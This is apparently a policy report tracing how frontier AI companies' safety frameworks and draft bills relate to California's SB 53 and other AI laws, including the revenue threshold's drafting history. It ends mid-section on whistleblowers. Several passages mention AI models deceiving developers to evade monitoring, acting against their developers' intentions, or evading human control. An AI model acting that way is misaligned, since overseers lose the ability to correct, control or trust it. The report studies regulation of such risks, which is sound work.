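# How AI Companies' Policy Proposals Have Shaped Enacted AI Law

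## What do AI companies propose, and which laws could their proposals have shaped?

AI companies' policy proposals set out how the developers of the most advanced AI models think governments should regulate them. Companies have made such proposals since 2023, and the proposals have become more like legislation over time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began by calling for licences. By October 2026 its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was circulating a draft bill in Congress. Over the same period, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on advanced AI, and the European Union issued a code of practice under its AI Act. Much of what these laws require resembles what the companies had proposed or were already doing. People disagree about whether the companies caused the resemblance and, if they did, whether that is good.

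The companies discussed here are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators have mostly used computing power as a stand-in. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad and adaptable model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Such a limit is called a FLOP threshold, after the floating-point operations it counts. The heavier duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. *What is California's AI safety law?*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, puts five to eight companies in that class, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. This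 list is more reliable than the commentary's mistaken claim that no current model reaches the threshold, which would leave the class more or less empty.

A blueprint is a document in which an AI company proposes the content of a law. It can be a page of principles or a complete bill. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) lists a few tenets for a disclosure law that a state, Congress or an international body could adopt. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 was a fuller policy paper, which the company developed into a draft bill. Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The US is advancing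 AI safety through state and federal action* that the company's "frontier safety blueprint" contains the essential elements of a federal framework.

In a safety framework, a developer explains how it tests its own models for severe risks, what results it would consider dangerous and what it would then do. The term is "frontier AI framework" in SB 53 and "Secure Development Framework" in Anthropic's 2025 blueprint. Safety frameworks are not entirely separate from policy proposals, since a company may publish its own rules partly in the hope that others will copy them. When Anthropic (2023) announced its first safety framework, it hoped to provide "useful inspiration to policymakers".

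A system card is a narrower document that a developer publishes with a particular model, summarising the tests, their results and the safeguards. SB 53 requires a "transparency report" for every new frontier model, and most of the required contents are routine, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all of this in a system card, so the companies' existing practice became one way of complying with the law.

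### The voluntary frameworks

Safety frameworks existed for two years before any American law required one. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 and claims to have been the first major AI company with such a policy. In its announcement, the company credited the approach to ARC Evals, a group at the non-profit Alignment Research Center that tested models for dangerous abilities. As Anthropic (2023) acknowledged, the policy also followed the spirit of government proposals then emerging in Britain, the EU and the United States, and its measures for existing models overlapped heavily with promises that the White House had obtained from several companies that July. If one of these ideas later appears in a statute, Anthropic's policy is therefore not its only possible source.

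The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities that were too unreliable to matter. A model reaches level 3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows low-level ability to act autonomously. Anthropic committed to test for warning signs during training, and to have stricter security in place before training a level 3 model and stricter safeguards against misuse before releasing one. It would pause if it became able to build larger models before it could meet these conditions.

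OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would grade each risk from low to critical, before and after safeguards. It would release a model only if its grades after safeguards were medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if they were high or lower. A "high" cyber grade, for instance, meant that a model could develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help.

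The third proposal came from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm. The company would test its models often enough to notice one approaching such a level, then apply a mitigation plan. It called the framework exploratory and aimed to have it fully working by early 2025.

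In all three documents, the company names a dangerous ability, tests for it and ties extra safeguards to the result. SB 53 now requires large developers to describe roughly the same sequence. The documents differ in how firmly the company commits itself. Anthropic promised to pause and OpenAI set ceilings, whereas Google DeepMind's mitigation plan was to take account of "the overall balance of benefits and risks". *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the framework in a comparison with the other two.

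The practice spread beyond these three firms on 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. An archive copy, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, describe how the company would stay below them, and explain what part, if any, outsiders played in checking. Each company also agreed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep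 the risk below its thresholds.

The companies probably helped shape that wording too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts twenty signatories, including later additions, and ranks the Seoul text among the lightest of nine sets of rules. It infers, but does not document, that governments negotiated the text with the firms in the weeks before the summit.

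Nobody could enforce these promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cited a Politico report that three of the four developers that had earlier agreed to let the British government test their models before release had not yet given access. When the magazine asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

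By the spring of 2025 all three pioneers had revised their frameworks. Google DeepMind's version 2.0, released in February, added the risk that a model might deceive its developers about its aims. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) reached version 2.1 in March. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, released in April, defined "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, close to the scale that Anthropic had chosen in 2023. California's legislators later set a much lower threshold in SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain listed kinds.

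When the laws arrived, publishing frameworks was a widespread practice, but any company could stop. Anthropic used this to argue for legislation in July 2025, writing that a statute would keep companies from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures. California's legislators reasoned similarly. In the findings that open SB 53, they credited the major developers with making published frameworks "an industry best practice", but added that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

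### Proposals and laws, 2023 to 2026

The state laws' dates come mainly from CSIS, and SB 53's starting date comes from *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Reuters reported OpenAI's September 2026 call.

| Date | Company proposals | Laws and codes |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI calls for licensing of powerful models | |
| June 2024 | | EU enacts the AI Act |
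| September 2024 | | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| 12 June 2025 | | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| 7 July 2025 | Anthropic proposes a transparency law | |
| July 2025 | | EU's general-purpose AI code appears |
| 29 September 2025 | | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2026 | | SB 53 takes effect |
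| June 2026 | Anthropic publishes its Advanced AI Framework | |
| June 2026 | OpenAI publishes its frontier safety blueprint | |
| By July 2026 | | Illinois approves SB 315 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules | |
| 2026 | | California's SB 813 and AB 1405, on outside checks of AI |
| 16 October 2026 | Anthropic confirms that it is circulating a draft federal bill | |

The right-hand column lists no federal statute. When Anthropic confirmed the draft, The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* noted that Congress had not passed any federal AI law and would not sit again until after the November elections. On 5 November, the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

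The dates rule out some influences. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act nearly four weeks before Anthropic published its first blueprint, so the bill it passed cannot have drawn on the published text. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December was different and could have. The EU's code came out in the same month as Anthropic's blueprint, so the older safety frameworks and the Seoul text are likelier models for it. Illinois legislators could have read Anthropic's 2025 blueprint and both earlier state laws before they settled SB 315. The voluntary frameworks of 2023 and 2024 came before every state law in the table.

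### How a bill passes in California

SB 53 is the hardest case to place, because its text changed while the companies were publishing their proposals. Its author, the legislator who introduced it and steered it through, was Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, a stricter bill on the same subject. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs the bill and helps to develop it, whereas in Congress a sponsor is a legislator. SB 53 had three sponsors, all advocacy groups: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. A September 2025 analysis by California Assembly committee staff listed the sponsors separately from the bill's supporters, which included Anthropic. Supporters have a much looser connection to a bill, and a company can support one without having written any of it. The staff also recorded opponents, and some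 groups that were opposed "unless amended", which amounts to an offer to bargain.

The bill then goes through committees and a full vote in its own house, and the same again in the other house. Committees can rewrite the bill. A California Assembly committee, for example, added annual third-party audits to SB 53, starting in 2030 so that the small auditing industry had time to grow. That clause was gone by the end of the session, and CSIS reports that the final law leaves outside assessment optional.

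If the second house changes a bill, the first must agree to the changes. The Senate passed SB 53 on 28 May 2025 and the Assembly passed it on 12 September, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*, a legislative tracker. A Senate floor analysis by the California Legislature attributes the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, the part that imposes duties on developers, to the Assembly's amendments, so the bill the Senate passed in May did not include those duties. Two documents published between the votes could have influenced the amendments: the June report on frontier AI policy that Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned from a group of experts, and Anthropic's blueprint of 7 July. The Senate accepted the Assembly's version by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

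The governor acts last and can sign or veto the bill. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and ordered the expert report at the same time. A legislator whose last bill was vetoed has good reason to write the next one with the governor in mind, so the veto power can shape a bill while it is being drafted.

### Five outcomes for a proposal

A legislature may accept some of the requests in a blueprint and refuse others, so each request has to be compared with the law separately. A request can be adopted, adopted in weaker form, strengthened, left out or reversed. Suppose that a company proposes a yearly outside audit for every frontier developer. A law that requires the audit adopts the request, while one that only requires developers to disclose whether they used an auditor adopts it in weaker form. A law that requires the audit and makes the auditor publish the findings strengthens the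 request. A law that doesn't mention audits leaves it out, and one that forbids regulators to demand audits reverses it.

Here, "weaker" and "stronger" describe the burden on the developer, not the quality of the law, since an extra report can cost a company a lot without making anyone safer. The comparison is with what the company asked for in writing, not with an earlier draft of the bill, and this choice can reverse the result. For example, SB 53's final text on outside assessors is weaker than the committee's version, but it would count as an addition when compared with a blueprint that asked for nothing on the subject.

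## How can one tell whether a company's proposal shaped a law?

Comparing a company's proposal with a statute shows how much of what the company asked for is in the law, but not why the two match. The company may have persuaded the legislators, the legislators may already have had the idea, or both may have taken it from someone else. Most of the evidence that could distinguish between these explanations is public, but all of it is incomplete.

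### What the evidence can prove

Identical wording seems to be the best evidence, because two people who agree on a policy will seldom express it in the same twenty words. A long shared passage nearly always means that somebody copied, but it does not show who. For example, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would have developers report any model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased Catastrophic Risk". SB 53 has almost exactly the same clause. Newsom signed SB 53 at least eight months before Anthropic's paper came out, but a reader who saw the two texts without their dates might conclude that a company had written California's law.

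The bill's drafts indicate which version Anthropic's text drew on. The clause did not yet include the words about increased risk in July 2025, when staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the bill for legislators in *SB 53* (2025). It included them by 11 September, the date of the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025). Anthropic almost certainly worked from the later wording, or from another text that had borrowed it.

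As that example suggests, the order of dates can rule out a source more reliably than it can confirm one. Even then, it rules out only the published document, because a company can propose an idea to legislators in a private meeting months before posting it on its website.

Comparing successive drafts of a bill narrows the search further. If a clause is missing from one version and present in the next, whatever prompted it probably happened before the second version, often shortly before. California is well suited to this comparison because committee staff print the proposed changes and explain them. However, drafts rarely record who asked for a change.

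Changes in a group's stated position can help show whether it influenced a law. If an opponent drops its opposition just as a clause disappears, the deletion was probably part of the reason. The record on SB 53 is less clear. The California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade associations were opposed "unless amended" in both July and September, although they thanked Wiener for his changes. Committee staff warned in September that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had gone into print only late the week before. The staff's list of registered positions includes Anthropic among the supporters but has no entry for OpenAI, Google, Meta or Microsoft. At the September hearing, Diane Dixon, the committee's vice-chair, asked why the large platforms had not taken a position, and Wiener replied that he could not speak for them.

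Lobbying disclosures can show that a company worked on a bill even if it said nothing about the bill in public. In California, organisations that employ lobbyists report every quarter which bills they tried to influence and how much they paid in total. They do not have to reveal which side they took or what wording they wanted, so a disclosure cannot connect a company to a particular clause.

People who drafted a law sometimes testify about it, and they know more than any of these documents can show. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the September hearing, records Wiener attributing his final amendments to intensive work "with stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the last round of amendments came out of negotiations with stakeholders and the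 governor's administration. This testimony is good evidence that the governor's office took part but poor evidence about companies, because "stakeholders" could mean almost anyone. Both men also needed the governor's signature, so they had every reason to stress how closely the bill followed his wishes.

### The common source

The most serious problem is that the company and the legislator may both have copied from a third text. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 drew inspiration for its scope from SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the June 2025 report by the governor's expert working group, all of which Anthropic could also read. Existing industry practice is another possible common source. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting the bill that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow".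 If a duty in SB 53 resembles one in Anthropic's blueprint, both may describe what the industry was doing in 2024.

CSIS attributes the broad agreement among frontier AI rules to "a complex coevolution between governments and companies". It compared nine sets of rules and found four duties in all of them: to adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. Because these duties are so common, finding them in a particular law is almost no help in telling where its drafters got them.

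A company's ideas can also enter law through a common source, without any lobbying. The expert working group quoted Google's documentation for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model and an OpenAI system card, in which the companies discussed how close their models were to certain danger thresholds. Committee staff read those quotations, noted that such thresholds were ubiquitous in the industry, and proposed that SB 53 make developers disclose theirs. The immediate source was the experts' report, but the idea of organising safety policy around thresholds came at least partly from the developers' own frameworks. It would have reached the legislature even if no company had hired a lobbyist.

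One can trace a law to a particular proposal by looking for places where the possible sources disagree. Scholars who work out which medieval manuscript a scribe copied similarly pay most attention to shared mistakes, since two scribes might both get a passage right without one copying the other. In legislation, the useful evidence is shared arbitrary choices, such as an odd definition, a number nobody had to pick, or a test that the other sources had rejected.

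### Research on influence

Some researchers have looked for copying on a much larger scale. Much of this work concerns the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group in which businesses and conservative state legislators prepare model bills for legislators to introduce in their own states. *The Legislative Influence Detector* (Burgess and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that compares model bills with state legislation. A search engine first picks out the bills most likely to match. An algorithm that biologists use to compare genetic sequences then lines up each pair of texts, rewarding matching words and penalising gaps, and returns the best-matching stretch. The program found 14,137 instances of reuse between model legislation and state bills and 45,405 between state bills. The amount of copying between state bills matters because legislators may take a lobby group's words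 from another state's law without ever having met the lobbyists.

USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity ran a similar search for their 2019 investigation *Copy, Paste, Legislate*. They found that over eight years legislators had copied at least 10,000 bills almost entirely from model legislation, and that more than 2,100 of those bills became law. These counts are minimums because the search could only match bills against models the reporters had obtained.

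Text matching can mistake stock legal phrases for copying, so researchers have to filter out boilerplate. It also misses paraphrases, and it cannot detect when a lobbyist gets a clause removed, because a deletion leaves no words to match. This last weakness is severe for frontier AI, where much of what companies want is the removal of provisions. The likelihood of copying also varies by legislature. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that legislators relied on ALEC's model bills most where they had little time and few staff to write their own. California's legislature works full time and employs many specialists, which makes wholesale copying less likely there than in most states.

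The best-known European example is LobbyPlag, a website that the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems and a group of German journalists launched in 2013. They compared lobbying papers with the amendments that members of the European Parliament had tabled to the draft General Data Protection Regulation. Some amendments repeated passages from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce word for word. This was strong proof that amendments copied lobbying papers, but members tabled nearly 4,000 amendments, and Parliament still had to vote on them and then negotiate with the national governments. A copied amendment may therefore have had no effect on the law.

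Preference-attainment studies measure how close a law ends up to what each group wanted, regardless of whether it uses the group's wording. A researcher places each group's position, the original proposal and the final law on a scale. Suppose the scale runs from 0 (no rules) to 100 (the strictest rules anyone wants). If a company wants 20, the first draft stands at 70 and the law ends up at 50, the outcome has moved 20 points towards the company but remains 30 points away. Heike Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) applied this method to 2,696 interest groups and 56 policy issues, estimating groups' positions from the words in their submissions to public consultations. It found that success depended more on the combined weight of everyone on the same side of an issue than on the features of any single group. *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall,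 2015) examined 70 legislative proposals and found that business did worse than citizens' groups, largely because it was often defending the status quo against institutions that wanted more regulation.

These scores measure success, not influence. A company gets a perfect score if it asks for what the legislature was about to do anyway, and a low one if it demands far more than it expects, even if it gets everything it privately hoped for. Andreas Dür made a related point in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008) and recommended combining such scores with interviews and process tracing, which means following a decision step by step through the documents.

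For frontier AI, researchers have to rely mainly on process tracing. Only a few states have passed frontier AI laws and only a few companies have published blueprints, which is too few cases for statistical analysis. The early blueprints are also short lists of principles, so they contain little text to match against the laws.

### Tracing the $100 million threshold

The revenue test in SB 53 suits process tracing because it is a number and its history is unusually well documented.

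| Date | Document | Dollar threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SB 1047, vetoed | Over $100 million | Cost of training a model |
| 2025 | New York's RAISE bill | At least $100 million | Cost of training a model |
| 7 July 2025 | Anthropic's blueprint | "On the order of" $100 million | Developer's annual revenue |
| 8 July 2025 | SB 53 as amended | None | |
| 16 July 2025 | Committee amendments to SB 53 | Over $100 million | Developer's annual gross revenue |
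| 5 September 2025 | SB 53 as amended | Over $500 million | Annual gross revenue, with affiliates |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's framework | Over $500 million | Annual revenue from AI |

The earlier rows weaken the impression, given by the step from 7 to 16 July alone, that a company dictated a number to a legislature. Wiener had written SB 1047, so he did not need Anthropic to suggest the $100 million figure. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* confirms that New York's legislators had used it too. It is also a round number, which different people can easily choose independently.

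The earlier bills do not explain the switch from a test of a model's training cost to a test of its developer's revenue. A start-up that had spent $150 million of its investors' money training a model, and had not yet sold anything, would have met SB 1047's cost test but not a revenue test.

Anthropic's post was the first of these documents to use revenue as a test. The company gave $100 million as an example that it had discussed internally, and invited start-ups to comment. It also gave annual spending of about $1 billion on research and development or capital as another possible test. Axios reported the proposal with the $100 million example, so the idea was public before the committee met.

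SB 53 as amended the next day still defined a large developer by computing power alone. For the 16 July hearing, committee staff proposed adding a revenue test and described $100 million as "a threshold recently referenced by Anthropic", with a footnote to the company's post. This is the strongest piece of evidence, because it shows that the staff had read the post and thought it worth citing to legislators. It does not quite prove that they got the idea there. They may have settled on the test for other reasons and then cited a developer to reassure members who worried about start-ups. The staff explained that the expert working group had found computing power an imperfect measure and that small companies needed protection.

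However, the working group is an unlikely source of the revenue test. The trade associations' September letter quotes its final report as saying that thresholds based on a developer's size "seem to be generally undesirable". The experts reasoned that a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build a risky model, while a size test may catch large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The EU's AI Act is also an unlikely source, since it starts from computing power and lets regulators consider factors such as training cost and number of users. All three sources that the staff listed for the bill's scope therefore pointed away from revenue, whereas Anthropic had suggested a revenue test nine days before the hearing. Anthropic's post is the most likely origin of the test, although somebody could have suggested the same thing in private. The evidence that the $100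 million amount came from Anthropic is much weaker, because that figure was already familiar. California also left out Anthropic's alternative test, which was based on spending.

By September the threshold was $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the increase, along with the removal of mandatory audits, among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", but did not say who had asked for it. The trade associations are the most obvious candidates, but in their letter they still objected to any test based on a developer's size and did not ask for a higher figure. Wiener told the September hearing that he did not want to burden start-ups as heavily as Google, Meta or OpenAI. That explains why he wanted a threshold but not why it was raised, since $100 million would have separated start-ups from Google just as well.

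The amendment that changed the revenue line also changed the duties of developers below it. The July version exempted them from its duties on developers, however powerful their models. The September version required them to publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. The amendment thus weakened the bill for a frontier developer with revenues of $300 million, which went from full duties to these lighter ones, but strengthened it for a frontier developer with revenues of $50 million, which previously had none.

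This episode is hard to score in a preference-attainment study because the result depends on which of Anthropic's statements is used. The law's revenue threshold differed by a factor of five from the figure in the company's July post. But by the standard of its September letter, which praised the bill for focusing on large companies and exempting smaller ones, Anthropic got what it wanted. The company had little direct stake in the choice of threshold, since its revenue exceeded both figures.

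The enacted law kept the $500 million threshold, and nine months later the same number appeared in Anthropic's framework. Anthropic probably took the number from the law. It had suggested a much lower figure before California settled on this one, and in 2026 it openly took its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53. However, it gave no source for the $500 million figure.

The rest of Anthropic's 2026 test differs from California's. SB 53 counts a company's entire revenue, as the blog post *More on SB 53* says of the bill, whereas Anthropic's test counts only revenue from AI. Anthropic's test also covers any developer that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development, an idea from the company's 2025 post, and it sets the computing threshold at 10^25 operations, the EU's figure, instead of California's 10^26. Anthropic may still have suggested the $500 million figure to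 Wiener's office in the summer of 2025 and reused its own number a year later. Neither the hearing nor the company's letter of support contains any sign of this, but a private conversation might not have left any.

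## How much of Anthropic's 2025 proposal is in California's SB 53?

SB 53 contains most of what Anthropic proposed on 7 July 2025. Under both texts, the developers of the most powerful models must write, publish and follow a safety framework, release a report with each new model, and not lie about their compliance. California left out Anthropic's proposals for a public certificate of compliance and a period in which developers could correct a violation without penalty. It also added several duties.

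That day, Anthropic published both the blog post that suggested its revenue threshold and the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. The framework sets out the same ideas in two pages of numbered provisions but differs from the post in places. For example, it would let an attorney general seek civil penalties, which the post does not mention. The framework is the fairer comparison with SB 53 because its numbered provisions are closer to a statute.

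| Subject | Anthropic's proposal, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Largest developers, by a mix of computing, test performance, revenue and R&D; start-ups exempt | Developers above 10^26 operations; full duties only above $500 million in revenue | Adopted, with changes in both directions |
| Safety framework | Develop and follow one | Write, implement, comply with and publish one, on more subjects | Strengthened |
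| Publication | Public, with justified redactions | Public, with justified redactions on slightly narrower grounds | Adopted |
| Self-certification | Public certificate of compliance | None | Left out |
| System card | Testing procedures, results and mitigations | Risk assessments, results, use of outside evaluators and other steps | Adopted |
| False statements | Ban on intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance | Ban on materially false or misleading statements about compliance or catastrophic risk; reasonable good-faith statements excused | Strengthened |
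| Whistleblowers | Existing law, plus a description of the company's own procedures | Express protections and an anonymous internal channel | Strengthened |
| Penalties | Civil penalties of unstated size for material violations | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Adopted, with a ceiling |
| Right to cure | 30 days | None | Left out |
| Flexible standards | Light requirements that can change with best practice | No prescribed tests or safeguards | Adopted |

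The two texts clearly share a structure, although only evidence about the drafting could show that California took it from Anthropic.

### Who and what the rules cover

Anthropic proposed identifying frontier developers by a combination of measures, including their models' performance on evaluations. SB 53 uses only computing power and revenue. A dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations would therefore fall outside the law, whatever its evaluation results. The proposed combination might have covered it, although Anthropic did not say whether a developer had to meet every measure or only some.

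In another respect, SB 53 covers more companies than Anthropic's proposal, which would have exempted start-ups and very small companies. Under SB 53, a company with almost no revenue that trains a model above the act's threshold still has the lighter reporting duties, must avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and must respect the rights of whistleblowers. Only the whistleblower rules have much force against such a company, because its employees can sue over retaliation, while the act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

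Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that cause significant harm by acting autonomously, against the intentions of their developers and users. SB 53 covers the same kinds of weapons, as well as models that evade human control. It adds cyberattacks and certain crimes, such as murder and theft, that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. For example, if a criminal tells a model to shut down the computers of several hospitals and then leaves it to work alone, the model is doing what its user wants, so Anthropic's definition seems to exclude the attack. SB 53 includes it if the harm is large enough.

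SB 53 sets high minimums for casualties and damage, whereas Anthropic's proposal refers to "significant harm" without giving a number. SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from falls in share value. The law therefore covers more kinds of event than Anthropic's proposal, but only when they are very large.

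### The safety framework

Anthropic's proposal would have required companies to "develop and follow" their frameworks. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish theirs. Without the duty to comply, a company could publish one policy and follow another.

The California Legislature listed ten subjects for the framework. Several are close to Anthropic's list: the standards the developer uses, how it tests for dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risks, and how it revises the framework. Others go beyond it, requiring a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model behaves) from theft, and responds to critical safety incidents. Anthropic also wanted each framework to name the corporate officer responsible for it. SB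 53 requires only a description of "internal governance practices", which a company could provide without naming anyone.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic listed its framework duties under "Pre-Deployment Requirements", and a company would have had to meet them before releasing a model. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reasoned that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, and that a public report on a released model would come too late to reveal them.

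Neither text specifies which tests a company must run or how safe a model must be. Anthropic argued in its July post that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. California accepted this approach. The committee's staff wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks.

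The drawback is that each developer writes the rules the state will enforce against it. Suppose one company promises to test every model for its ability to help make dangerous pathogens, and never to release one that scores above a stated level, while another promises to carry out "appropriate evaluations". The Attorney General could easily prove that the first company had broken its promise, but would struggle to prove that the second had. Both SB 53 and Anthropic's proposal therefore give a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, although customers, employees and the press may push for specific ones.

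As Anthropic had wanted in July, SB 53 prevents a large developer from withdrawing its framework, but not from weakening it. The developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, and review the framework at least once a year. In a post published shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic accurately wrote that companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly".

Anthropic also wanted legislators to review the size thresholds periodically. SB 53 gives this job to the state's Department of Technology, which must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027. It has to consider whether developers could tell before training a model that the law would apply to them, and whether outsiders could check. The department can only advise, so the Legislature would have to pass another bill to change the definitions.

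### Publication, redaction and certification

Both texts let developers redact sensitive parts of the documents they publish if they explain the omissions. Anthropic would have allowed them to remove trade secrets, confidential business information, and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the security of the model. SB 53 allows redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It does not mention confidential business information, a broader category than trade secrets because a company can treat almost any internal document as confidential. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted information for five years, the same period Anthropic had suggested for keeping copies of the framework.

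The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to the duty to justify redactions, telling the committee that it would be better not to require disclosure of such information at all. Anthropic had proposed more openness on this point than the associations wanted, and the enacted law matches Anthropic's position.

SB 53's clearest omission is self-certification. Anthropic proposed that companies confirm before releasing a model that they had implemented their frameworks, and that they certify their compliance on a public website. SB 53 requires neither. The nearest equivalent is a summary in the transparency report of the steps a large developer has taken to meet its framework's requirements.

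The certificate in Anthropic's plan was meant to make a ban on lying about compliance more effective, since a company that never comments on its compliance cannot lie about it. It would also have given executives a reason to check the facts before putting the company's name to them. California needed the certificate less, because SB 53 makes failure to comply with the framework a violation even if the company has said nothing. But the Attorney General still has to find out about the failure, and a false public certificate would have been useful evidence.

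### The system card

The transparency report in California's SB 53 is very similar to the system card Anthropic proposed. Anthropic wanted the card to summarise a model's testing procedures, the results, and the mitigations that the framework required. SB 53 requires similar summaries from large developers and adds the role of outside evaluators, but it does not specifically require an account of testing procedures. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on privacy and data policy, counts the removal of testing disclosures among the changes that reduced developers' obligations.

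The timing is also similar. A developer must publish the report when it first deploys a model or a substantially modified version. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party. Giving it to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation does not count, so independent testers can examine an unreleased model before the developer publishes the report.

To justify mandatory disclosure, committee staff cited the governor's expert working group, which had drawn a comparison with the tobacco industry's concealment of its knowledge that smoking caused lung cancer. AI developers likewise know more about their products' risks than anyone else. The staff added that existing model cards varied so much in detail that some models could falsely appear safer than others. SB 53 only partly solves this problem, because it lists the subjects a large developer must summarise but does not specify how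 much detail is required.

### False statements

Anthropic's proposal and SB 53 both prohibit companies from misleading people about their compliance. Anthropic's proposal covered "intentionally false or materially misleading statements" related to compliance with the framework. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements, with no requirement of intent, and also covers statements about the catastrophic risks of a developer's models and how it manages them. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

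SB 53 excuses a developer's false statement only if it was both honest and reasonable. Suppose three large developers each announce, wrongly, that they have run every test their framework requires. Developer A knows that it skipped some. Developer B checked carefully but did not notice that a test was missing. Developer C sincerely believes its announcement but never checked. SB 53 should excuse B but not A. C was honest but probably not reasonable, so it would probably be liable.

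Anthropic's version would have covered A. Whether it would have covered C depends on whether "intentionally" applies to misleading statements as well as false ones, which is ambiguous in the text. The July post suggests it does, since it describes the aim as concentrating enforcement on "purposeful misconduct". On that reading, SB 53 is stricter than the proposal, even though SB 53's good-faith exception was a late concession that weakened an earlier draft.

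### Whistleblowers

The greatest difference in legal design concerns whistleblowers. California's Labor Code already protected employees who had reasonable cause to believe that the information they disclosed showed a violation of the law. But a company that ignored its own voluntary safety policy might not be breaking any law. The governor's working group, quoted by the committee, gave the example of a company releasing a model without following its safety protocol.

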